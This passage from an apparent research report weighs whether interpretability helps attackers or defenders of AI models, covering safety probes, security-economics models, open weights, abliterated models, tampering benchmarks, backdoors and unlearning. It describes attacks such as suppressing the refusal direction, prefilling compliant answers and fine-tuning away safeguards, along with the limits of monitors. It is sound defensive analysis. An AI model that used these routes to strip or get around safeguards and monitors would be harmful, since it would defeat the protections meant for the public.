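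The probe also did worse on less familiar requests. It wrongly flagged 12 percent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It gave unsafe requests phrased differently from its training examples an average score of 0.49, just below the threshold for an alarm. When Kwon trained the probe on harmful requests from several sources, it caught more harmful requests, but false alarms on those harmless questions rose from 12 to 64 percent.

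Kwon tried to restore refusal as well as detect its failure. In the smallest model, pushing activations along the harm direction throughout restored refusals of harmful requests to 83 percent at best, but the model also refused 40 percent of harmless requests. A more targeted repair moved activations early in the answer toward their usual state during a refusal. It restored refusals of harmful requests to about 75 percent and raised refusals of harmless ones only from 12 to 18 percent. The more detailed knowledge worked better than a single direction here, whereas the most detailed version had worked worst for Winninger and colleagues, who were attacking models. Two sets of experiments on small models can't establish a pattern, but if this one held, further progress in interpretability would help defenders more than attackers.

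### Larger models are easier to read

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that harm becomes easier to detect in larger models. This supports the argument for probes, which would weaken over time if detection became harder. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were tested on six tasks: judging whether a statement is true, and detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claims), violations of a content policy, harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmful requests hidden in material an AI agent reads.

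Public datasets were too small or too easy to show a trend, so Wu and Wei built one for each task, with up to a million labeled examples. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe can't do well just by spotting suspicious vocabulary. In one pair, one request is for a printer that can make passable banknotes, and the other is for a printer that can make stage money.

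Wu and Wei measure a probe's error with a standard score called AUROC. For a harm probe, this is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The error is 1 minus AUROC, so a perfect probe has an error of 0 and guessing gives 0.5. With a million labels, the error fell as models grew, according to a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, A is the predicted error for a model with 1 billion parameters, and α determines how quickly the error falls as models grow. For the Qwen2.5 family on truth judgement, using a probe that reads every layer, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. A model with 7 billion parameters should have an error of 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098. For 72 billion, the formula gives about 0.059, close to the measured 0.056. Each doubling in size reduces the error by 14 percent, so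 halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large.

A law of the same form fitted all five model families and all six tasks, with different constants. Doubling model size reduced the error on truth judgement by 24 percent in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7 percent in Ministral-3. The fit was loosest for policy violations, possibly because the labels came from both human votes and automated judgments.

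Larger models also need fewer labels. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 to cover half the distance between guessing and its lowest achievable error, while the 72-billion-parameter model needed only 240. A second law describes the error after training on D labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the last fraction equals 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels are added, the fraction shrinks toward zero and the error approaches E(N). B was 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on truth judgement. The formula multiplies the number of labels by the square root of the model's size, so each label counts twice as much on a model four times as large. The predicted errors for two model sizes are below.

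| Labels | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

These are rough figures, because the formula typically missed the measured errors by about 0.03 and once by 0.115.

The square root comes from measurements, which don't explain why size helps. Size probably helps because larger models separate concepts more cleanly in their activations. In the toy model at the start of this report, the direction was the arrow between two averages. Estimating that arrow well takes many examples if individual requests are scattered widely around those averages, but only a few if they are tightly clustered.

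The practical benefit for developers is that they can plan. Hobbhahn doubted that interpretability allowed much preparation, because people need a network before they can interpret it. The scaling laws ease that limit somewhat. Based only on the smaller models in a family, they predicted the next larger model's probe error to within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases. In 73 percent of 45 cases, they also correctly predicted whether collecting more labels or moving to a larger model would be the cheaper way to reach a target error. For a new kind of harm with no labels, Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons can serve as detectors. These generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

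Wu and Wei fitted their laws to base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants, whereas a company would monitor the finished assistant. The evidence on finished models is limited but mostly encouraging. On truth judgement, the simpler of the two probe types had lower errors on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 than on the base versions at every model size.

### What a fixed test leaves out

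The main objection is that a probe can detect harm accurately on fixed test data and still be easy to fool on purpose. Wu and Wei's jailbreak dataset disguises requests in 261 ways, nearly all taken from public collections made without this probe in mind. An error of 0.06 means the probe misranks about 6 in 100 pairs of harmful and harmless examples. But attackers look for the kind of input the probe gets wrong, rather than drawing examples at random, and can reuse it once they find it.

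Model size might help either side in such a search. If larger models represent harm more robustly, an attacker may have to change a request so much that the answer is no longer useful. But a larger model also has more activations for an attacker to influence. The scaling laws are compatible with both possibilities because they describe average errors on data that doesn't change in response to the probe.

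The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their effectiveness or limits well. One of the two probe designs that Wu and Wei tested comes from Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks, which people have tried to break. Wu and Wei's results cover only the defender's side of the offense-defense balance. A developer can use them to estimate how many labels a monitor will need, but not what resources an attacker would need to get past it.

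## The case that conditions decide

On a third view, who gains from understanding how a model works depends on conditions, such as how quickly defenders can repair a weakness and whether attackers would have found it anyway. Both preceding cases rest instead on the assumption that this understanding tends to help one side. Most of the theoretical models behind the third view come from computer security and the study of war, and they are useful here because their conditions are precise enough to check.

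### Making flaws easier for everyone to find

Programmers have long argued about whether publishing a program's source code makes the program safer. Supporters expect many readers to find its flaws, while opponents point out that attackers can read the code too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions publication makes no difference to security in the long run.

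In his model, people test a program at random, and each flaw has its own rate E, the chance that a single test reveals it. The chance that a flaw is still hidden after t tests is e^(−Et). Adding up E × e^(−Et) over all the flaws gives the rate at which further tests reveal flaws, and for a large program this comes to roughly

K / t

K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Progress is slow because testers find the easy flaws early and are left with the hard ones. If K is 1 and testers have worked for 10,000 hours, the next flaw should take about another 10,000 hours to find.

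If hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find, an attacker's tests succeed only 1/λ as often. But the defenders also worked without the source code, so their t hours of testing removed only as many flaws as t/λ hours would have removed with it. The rate is (1/λ) × K / (t/λ), which is K / t again. With λ = 5, the defenders' 10,000 hours without the source code were equivalent to 2,000 hours with it. An attacker with the source code would need about 2,000 hours to find a flaw, and one without it needs five times as long, or about 10,000 hours.

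As with source code, the same cancellation would apply to an interpretability tool that makes a model's weaknesses easier to find, if both sides had it from the start. In practice, a tool often arrives after developers have done much of their testing. Suppose a developer has tested a model for 10,000 hours when someone publishes a tool that makes searching five times as fast. The attacker's expected search immediately drops from 10,000 hours to 2,000, and the developer has to test for another 8,000 hours with the tool to bring it back to 10,000. Anderson describes the same effect when a company gives its testers the source code. The product initially seems less reliable and soon recovers, but the company has to fix many more flaws. Attackers can therefore do very well for a period even if the two sides are equal in the long run, and such periods may keep recurring if the field keeps producing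 new tools.

### What breaks the symmetry

A later version of the argument, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, spells out the assumptions. There must be enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent and follow the same distribution, testers must find them at random, and developers must fix them immediately. Anderson thought the available data supported treating software flaws as independent, and that there were enough of them for statistics to apply. But he expected most real systems to depart from the ideal in important ways, and meant the theorem to direct attention to those departures.

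Developers rarely fix flaws immediately. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. One company that Anderson's team warned about a flaw spent the whole grace period before publication arguing over which department was to blame. Testing isn't random either, and people who want to break a system find more flaws than people its maker pays to check it. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption.

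Flaws that share a cause can help either attackers or defenders. Many flaws in operating systems were stack overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it. Attackers could at first search for these automatically, but defenders later built tools against the entire class. Attackers fared better against the special processors that protect bank customers' PINs. Hardly anyone outside the payment industry examined these processors for about 20 years, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

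A refusal direction is also a shared weakness, since Arditi and colleagues used the same procedure to find one in all 13 models they studied. It could end like the stack overflow or like the PIN processors, depending on whether developers can change what the models have in common.

The most troubling exception for defenders is a system with a huge number of flaws that are each very hard to find. Anderson imagines a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker, who needs only one flaw, would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. If a tool makes searching five times as fast for both, the attacker needs 200 hours and the defender's chance rises to 1 in 200. Because searching faster hardly helps these defenders,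 they need a way to remove many flaws at once.

### When publishing helps

Anderson's theorem concerns what happens when both sides can see more. Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University, asked when someone who knows about a weakness should tell others. *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) starts from two clichés that can't both hold everywhere, "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships." His model, summarized in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, distinguishes four situations by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

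| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The open-source case for disclosure depends on attackers learning little they didn't know, defenders improving their designs, and the improvements reaching everyone who needs them. The military case is the reverse, since an army that published a map of its minefields would help the enemy and learn little in return. Results about refusal seem to belong under information sharing, because they have helped both sides considerably. The model has no general answer for that category, where much depends on whether the finding can reach defenders without reaching attackers.

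Swire also explains why secrecy works better for armies than for software. A hidden defense works best the first time someone attacks it. If attackers can easily make repeated attempts and learn from each one, they soon discover what the defender was hiding. They can do this to firewalls, popular programs and encryption methods, and they can also send a chatbot thousands of requests. Keeping secret which requests a model refuses therefore helps little. Keeping an internal monitor secret may help more, since a blocked answer reveals less about what triggered the block.

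In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) argues that the amount attackers learn from each attempt, L in Swire's model, is harder to estimate than Swire allows, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a reply that L is often hard to estimate. This is a serious problem for anyone using the model to decide what to publish, because the answer depends on L and neither Shostack nor Swire offers a way to measure it.

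Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) applies this kind of reasoning to AI research. It responds to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI initially held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile. Critics of the delay also borrowed arguments from software security, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

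"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" replaces Swire's two variables with lists of factors. Attackers gain from a publication if they wouldn't have obtained the knowledge otherwise and can use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to produce it. For defenders, the same two factors matter, along with how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. The framework has no formula for weighing these factors against each other.

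Software largely meets the conditions that favor defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. In other fields, defenders gain much less from publication. Publishing how to make a virus does little for defense if nobody can develop a vaccine, as with HIV. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software.

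Their factors give mixed results when applied to the refusal direction. Experts could have found it themselves, and a complete novice can't do much with a research paper. But a paper often leads others to build tools, and someone who can't estimate a direction can still download a model with refusal already removed. This makes the Goldilocks zone much larger than the paper alone would suggest. Training has also made one Llama model much harder to attack this way, which suggests that defenders have partial solutions. A company can apply such a solution to a closed model immediately.

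Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A single team that withheld the refusal direction would probably have achieved little, because the method is so simple, but the field as a whole had more of a choice. This principle is about what researchers should do, though, and it doesn't change the forecast, because if others are going to publish, attackers will get the knowledge whatever one team decides.

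### When both sides try harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe use their function for attack success, F(A, D), to ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their software example is the search for zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A program has N flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left, and the attacker spends A units and the defender D. If neither finds every flaw, the expected number of zero-days is

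S = A × (N − D) / N

The defender has missed a share (N − D) / N of the A flaws that the attacker finds. The table applies this formula to a program with 10 flaws. The last two columns show the effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day, and that effort divided by the defender's.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker spends the same | Attacker's effort for one zero-day | Attacker's effort per unit of defender's |
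|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |

When both sides spend little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attacker finds is useful. As both spend more, the attacker gains until the defender has found half the flaws. After that, the attacker's extra searching mostly turns up flaws the defender already knows. At 10 units, the defender has found every flaw. The attacker's absolute cost rises throughout the table, while the cost ratio falls and then recovers.

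In this model, better tools have the same effect as more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated searches for flaws to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, other things being equal. Interpretability would do the same if it made both sides better at finding weaknesses.

The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear and that each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the basic pattern holds even with some correlation between discoveries and diminishing returns to effort. They add that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws more often. That would favor defenders and could cancel the attackers' early gain, so the short-run effect of automation is uncertain.

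They find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate forces on a gap in a thinly held border, but a defender with enough troops can hold the whole border. In general, four conditions are enough to produce the pattern. First, a defender who fully covers a point can stop attacks there. Second, a defender who invests enough can cover every point. Third, lower investment leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit. Fourth, overall success depends on success at the individual points, so an attacker needs only one gap to do damage but cannot succeed without one.

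The condition most in doubt for AI models is that defenders can eventually cover everything. It could hold if jailbreaks have a limited number of causes that researchers can identify and remove. But if almost unlimited other jailbreaks remain after every repair, attackers and defenders might never reach the stage that favors defenders, even if both put in more effort.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defense as an example of a contest that may never reach that stage. Suppose each interceptor has an 85 percent chance of destroying the missile it targets. On average, 15 missiles get through when 100 face 100 interceptors, and 150 get through when 1,000 face 1,000. Similarly, if a monitor misses a fixed share of jailbreaks, successful attacks grow in proportion to attempts, even if the company checks every request. Interpretability that only helps defenders intercept attacks might therefore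 never produce the reversal they could expect from finding and removing weaknesses.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that the result applies only to defenders who invest. Large technology companies do, but many others are what the paper calls trailing-edge organizations, which rely on old software and spend little on security. In a UK government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If attackers keep improving while such a company does nothing, A rises and D stays fixed, and in the model the attacker gets steadily more zero-days. The same could happen to smaller AI developers that lack researchers to act on new findings.

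### Defenses that attackers wear down

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw that the defender has found is no longer any use to the attacker. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, instead models a contest in which attackers adapt to whatever the defender deploys, so that defenses lose some of their effect. The setting is hacking, with both sides investing in AI. The chance of a breach is

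q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance before either side invests in AI, and d is the defender's investment. The attacker's investment, a, increases the strength of attacks, h, which starts at 1, and reduces the effectiveness of each unit of defense, δ. The loss in δ is the "adversarial discount" of the title. The remaining term, s, is how much useful information the defender has about attacks.

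Bono then defines R as the attacker's marginal effectiveness divided by the defender's. It compares how much one more unit of attack raises the chance of a breach with how much one more unit of defense lowers it. Above 1, the extra unit does more for the attacker. Writing h′ and δ′ for how fast h and δ change as the attacker invests more, the formula is

R = h′(1 + δds) / (hδs) + |δ′|d / δ

The first term is the return from stronger attacks. The second, which Bono calls the erosion premium, is the extra return from making existing defenses less effective. The premium is zero if the defender has deployed nothing and grows in proportion to d, so attackers gain more from adapting when the defender invests more.

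As an invented example, suppose h = √(1 + a), δ = 1 / (1 + a/3), s = 1 and q₀ = 0.5. Before anyone invests, R is 0.5, so a unit of defense has twice the effect of a unit of attack. The table shows what happens at three levels of defense once the attacker has invested 3 units.

| Defender's investment | Return from stronger attacks | Erosion premium | R | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
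| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 40% |

As the defender invests more, R rises above 1, but the chance of a breach falls from 67 to 40 percent. A high R therefore means that the next unit of investment will do more for the attacker than for the defender, not that the defender is losing or was wrong to invest. R also leaves out prices, since Bono measures investment in units of deployed AI rather than dollars. If a unit of attack costs three times as much as a unit of defense, the defender may still get more for each dollar at an R of 1.42.

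Bono proves that under certain conditions the contest settles at a single level of investment on each side, wherever it began, rather than escalating forever. One sufficient condition is that attackers' investment does not erode defenses too quickly. If δ shrinks exponentially, for example, there may be several possible outcomes. When erosion is strong but still within the limit, both sides end up spending heavily.

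Bono's main result concerns a defender with many points to protect. If the defender's capacity to process information is spread across N of them, the starting value of R is

R₀ = αN / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

where α is the initial value of h′, δ₀ is the initial value of δ, and γ measures how much the information from one point helps at the others, from 0 to 1. Suppose α / (δ₀s) is 0.5. With 10 points and no sharing, R₀ is 5. It falls to 2.6 when γ is 0.1 and to 0.9 when γ is 0.5. With complete sharing it is 0.5, the same as for a single point.

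This suggests one way interpretability could help defenders. A harmful request can be written in many languages and disguised in many ways. If every version leaves the same trace in a model's activations, a probe that detects the trace covers them all, and γ is near 1. If a filter has to learn each disguise separately, γ is closer to 0. Yin and colleagues found that disguised requests kept part of the harm signal, so the true value may be in between. But Bono's model includes no penalty for relying on one signal everywhere, and Anderson's PIN processors show that a shared design can fail everywhere at once.

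Whether more investment eventually helps defenders depends on how attackers work. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model fits better if attackers search a limited stock of weaknesses that stay fixed once repaired, while Bono's fits better if attackers redesign their attacks around each new monitor. Attackers on AI models can do both, so neither model is likely to be right on its own.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

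Anderson's theorem and the zero-day model both assume that defenders repair whatever they find. The following illustration, which comes from none of these papers, drops that assumption. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw in a model with probability p, independently of each other, and defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find. An attacker can use a flaw they have found unless the defenders have both found it and fixed it, which happens with probability pf. The share of all flaws left exploitable is therefore

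p(1 − pf)

If f is 1, this is the zero-day model with equal effort on both sides. Better understanding that both sides share raises p.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (p) | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.495 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

With f = 0.9, growing understanding helps attackers at first and defenders later. With f = 0, defenders learn about the flaws but fix none, so the exploitable share is p and attackers keep gaining as understanding grows. With f = 0.5, attackers also keep gaining, but they gain less.

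As p increases, the exploitable share changes at a rate of 1 − 2pf, so it rises until p reaches 1/(2f) and falls after that. Since p can't be more than 1, the share starts to fall before understanding is complete only if f is greater than one half. At f = 0.9, the turning point is p = 0.56. At f = 0.6, it is p = 0.83, and the share then falls only slightly, from 0.417 to 0.400 at complete understanding.

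Defenders can also pass the turning point and still be worse off than when they started. At f = 0.9, complete understanding leaves 10 percent of flaws exploitable, the same share as when each side finds only one flaw in nine. If both sides currently find fewer than that, defenders would be safer if neither learned more, even though they fix 90 percent of the flaws they find.

The result changes if one side is better at finding flaws. Suppose attackers find a share a of the flaws, and defenders find a share d and fix a fraction f of those. The share left exploitable is then a(1 − df). With f = 0.9, this is 0.095 if attackers find 0.5 and defenders 0.9, and 0.495 if those rates are swapped. When defenders find only 80 percent as many flaws as attackers, f has to exceed 0.625 for shared progress ever to help defenders. When they find 50 percent as many or fewer, shared progress doesn't help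 them even if they fix every flaw they find.

The outcome also depends on whether the two sides find flaws independently. If they use the same published methods and find the same flaws, the exploitable share is p(1 − f). For p = 0.5 and f = 0.9, that is 0.05, compared with 0.275 when they find flaws independently. There is no turning point, because each discovery still gives attackers slightly more to exploit, but defenders are better off than with independent searches at every level of p below 1. Developers therefore benefit from knowing which methods attackers use, even if a different method would find more flaws.

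New flaws can offset progress on old ones. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, p is 0.5 and f is 0.9. Then 27.5 of the flaws are exploitable on average. If the next model has 200 flaws and p rises to 0.9, the exploitable share falls from 0.275 to 0.171, but the average number of exploitable flaws rises to 34.2. Even if that number fell, the drop may not help much against an attacker who needs only one flaw.

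Slow repairs lower the effective value of f. If a model is in service for a year and repairs take six months, even the flaws that developers fix are open half the time. An f of 0.9 then averages 0.45 over the year, which is below the threshold. If repairs took three months, the average would be 0.675. For weights that people have already downloaded, f is close to zero, because a developer can't make anyone install the repair.

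## Who can see inside the model

Whether defenders can repair the flaws they find depends largely on who holds the model's weights. The case for defenders is strongest if only developers can see inside their models. Much of the evidence for attackers comes from open-weight models, whose internals attackers and defenders can both inspect.

### Three kinds of access

A developer can keep a model closed or release its weights. Attackers who can't inspect a closed model may study a surrogate, a model they can inspect and use to prepare attacks on the closed one.

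| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed model attacked through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read its internal activity | Its owner | Anyone | Its owner, while the attacker reads the surrogate |
| Who can change it | Its owner | Anyone, in their own copy | Its owner, while the attacker changes the surrogate |
| Who can repair it | Its owner, for all users at once | Anyone, but only in their own copy | Its owner, for all users at once |

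The owner of a closed model can run probes on every request, retrain the model when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw it if necessary. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that some owners let customers fine-tune a closed model through their service, so a customer can sometimes change a model without being able to see its internals. But the owner can screen the training data and still controls the resulting model.

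Releasing the weights permanently ends most of this control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* states that developers can no longer monitor use, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, choose who has access or withdraw the model. Other people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines.

Ordinary software also spreads beyond its maker's control, but its security flaws put most users at risk, so they have a reason to install updates. A model's refusals mainly protect people other than the user. Someone who wants help with a weapon would rather keep the unrepaired copy, so even a perfect repair wouldn't reach the people it was meant to stop.

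Open weights also help defenders. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, requires them, and nearly all the studies of refusal described so far used open-weight models. The owner of a closed model can use that research to repair its own model, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded. Public research on open-weight models may therefore protect closed models more than it protects the models it studied.

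An attacker who works through a surrogate can study the surrogate's internals in detail without seeing the target's. The attack may fail on the target, and the target's owner can watch the attempts and respond. But the owner can't take away the surrogate, so the attacker can keep preparing new attacks on it in private.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the same access as if the weights had been openly released. The thief could also develop attacks on an exact copy of the deployed model, at least until the owner changed the deployed version. Unlike a developer who has released weights, the owner could still repair the version that everyone else uses.

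### Altered copies

The last control a developer has before releasing a model's weights is to delay the release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by early October someone had published a copy without those safeguards and advertised it for hacking. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, took that copy down, but other altered models from the same uploader stayed up.

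Such copies are common. People usually call a model "abliterated" if someone has removed its refusal direction. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, uses Hugging Face's own listing to count over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. NPR credits NCITE, a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, with the finding that abliterated models outnumber models altered in other ways.

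NCITE's finding matters more here than the total because it is the clearest sign that interpretability results are used outside laboratories. People could already remove refusals by further training, but an interpretability result has given them a more popular method. NCITE's finding doesn't show how many of the altered models would exist without the newer method, since their makers could have used further training instead.

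Other counts define the category differently. Stokel-Walker reports that in July more than 6,500 models carried at least one of three common labels for models without refusals. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that over 9,000 models had "abliterated" in their names by late November. A year earlier, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had identified over 11,000 uncensored models by tracing how models and training data were related, a method that also finds models without such labels. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories. Only NPR's two counts are roughly comparable with each other, and they suggest tenfold growth in about two years. All of these figures count uploads, so they may include several versions of the same original model.

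*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent of unsafe requests on average, and modified models with substantially more. Stokel-Walker describes tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. In a separate test, the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. An attacker needs both the compliance shown in the first result and the capability shown in the second.

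Sometimes a model refuses so little that an interpretability-guided attack on its refusals would add almost nothing. When AISI tested the hacking skills of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, their safeguards barely interfered.

The harm that altered models do is much harder to estimate. In April 2026, NCITE (2026) let members of Congress try some of them. The chair of the House Homeland Security Committee asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. This shows that the model complied readily, but not that its answer was useful. NPR found that evidence of how people use these models is growing but only anecdotal, because the models run on users' own computers. Some uses are legitimate, such as security research or simulating a possible terrorist attack for the police.

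A website that removes an altered model can't delete the copies people already have, but removal can still hinder people who couldn't alter the model themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards on their own, but that this is some way from mass distribution. But according to Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, work that once took a senior data scientist at a leading lab now takes an internet connection and a $400 laptop.

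People who download a model with its refusals removed also risk getting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. Harabor and colleagues ask how a user would know if the person who altered the model had added one. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the models' activations in chosen directions. A direction built from general questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger itself worked better, but the attacker knows the trigger and a user wouldn't, since it isn't easy to find in the weights. Full access to a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a user can repair it.

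### Safeguards built to survive release

Hossain and colleagues sort defenses against tampering by when they act. Some change the model's safety training before release, some restrict later training, and some repair a model after tampering. Restricting and repairing require control over what happens to the model, so they suit companies that offer further training as a service. The developer of an open-weight model has to build the defense into the weights.

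*TamperBench* tests how well that works. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model with defenses built in. The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways and searched for the most damaging version of each attack. They scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost its abilities may sound harmful without being much help to anyone.

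Every model, including the five with built-in defenses, had at least one weakness that brought its score above 0.74. Eight of the nine kinds of tampering were forms of further training, which needs no interpretability, and one of these was typically the most damaging. Two of the eight used harmless training data to represent people who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for an innocent purpose.

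Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that papers introducing defenses against harmful training often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers tested the defenses, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

A defense against further training may also leave a model open to other attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examines two defenses, TAR and SEAM. TAR trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it, and SEAM is meant to make harmful retraining ruin the model's general abilities. Kuo and colleagues attacked the protected models without retraining them. One attack suppressed the refusal direction. The other, which needs no interpretability, supplied the first words of a compliant answer. The table gives each attack's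 success rate on one set of harmful requests, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Protection | No attack | First words supplied | Refusal direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The guided attack's large lead comes partly from an uneven comparison. The researchers tried up to 96 versions of the guided attack on each request and counted a success if any version worked, but they tried only one version of the unguided attack. When they used a single version of the guided attack, chosen beforehand using other requests, it still worked 58 percent of the time against SEAM. Against TAR it worked only 6 percent of the time, slightly less often than the unguided attack. So interpretability clearly helped against SEAM, but much of its apparent advantage against TAR came from repeated attempts.

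TAR's results on another set of requests are hard to interpret. The model complied with 29 percent of them before any attack, and the paper gives its compliance after the full guided attack as both 33 and 77 percent. TAR was also one of the five defenses in *TamperBench*, where at least one kind of tampering defeated it.

Kuo and colleagues propose also training models to resist suppression of the refusal direction, which can be added to either defense. They report that this lowers attack success rates by 10 to 20 percent. Even a drop of 20 percentage points would leave the attack on SEAM working more than half the time. They attribute these failures to the defenses suppressing harmful answers but leaving the knowledge behind them in place.

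### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A developer can avoid that problem by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as earlier defenses had withstood. The filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

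Filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes white-box access less useful to an attacker. An attacker can suppress a refusal direction to reach knowledge that a model has, but cannot extract knowledge that it never learned, and so has to find the dangerous material and supply it. O'Brien and colleagues found that this is also the weak point of filtering, because filtered models could still use dangerous information provided in context, for example by a search tool.

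Filtering also depends on separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Anthropic, which has developed an experimental method called GRAM for controlling access to dangerous knowledge, warns that some of it may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. It hasn't tested GRAM on models as large as the most advanced ones. Hacking is likely to be a hard case, because repairing software flaws takes much the same skills as exploiting them. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who later notices a gap can't close it in copies already in circulation.

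Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that others had trained to forget what they knew about hacking. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes their test, which used 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the models scored close to 25 percent, about what guessing would achieve, when asked to pick A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

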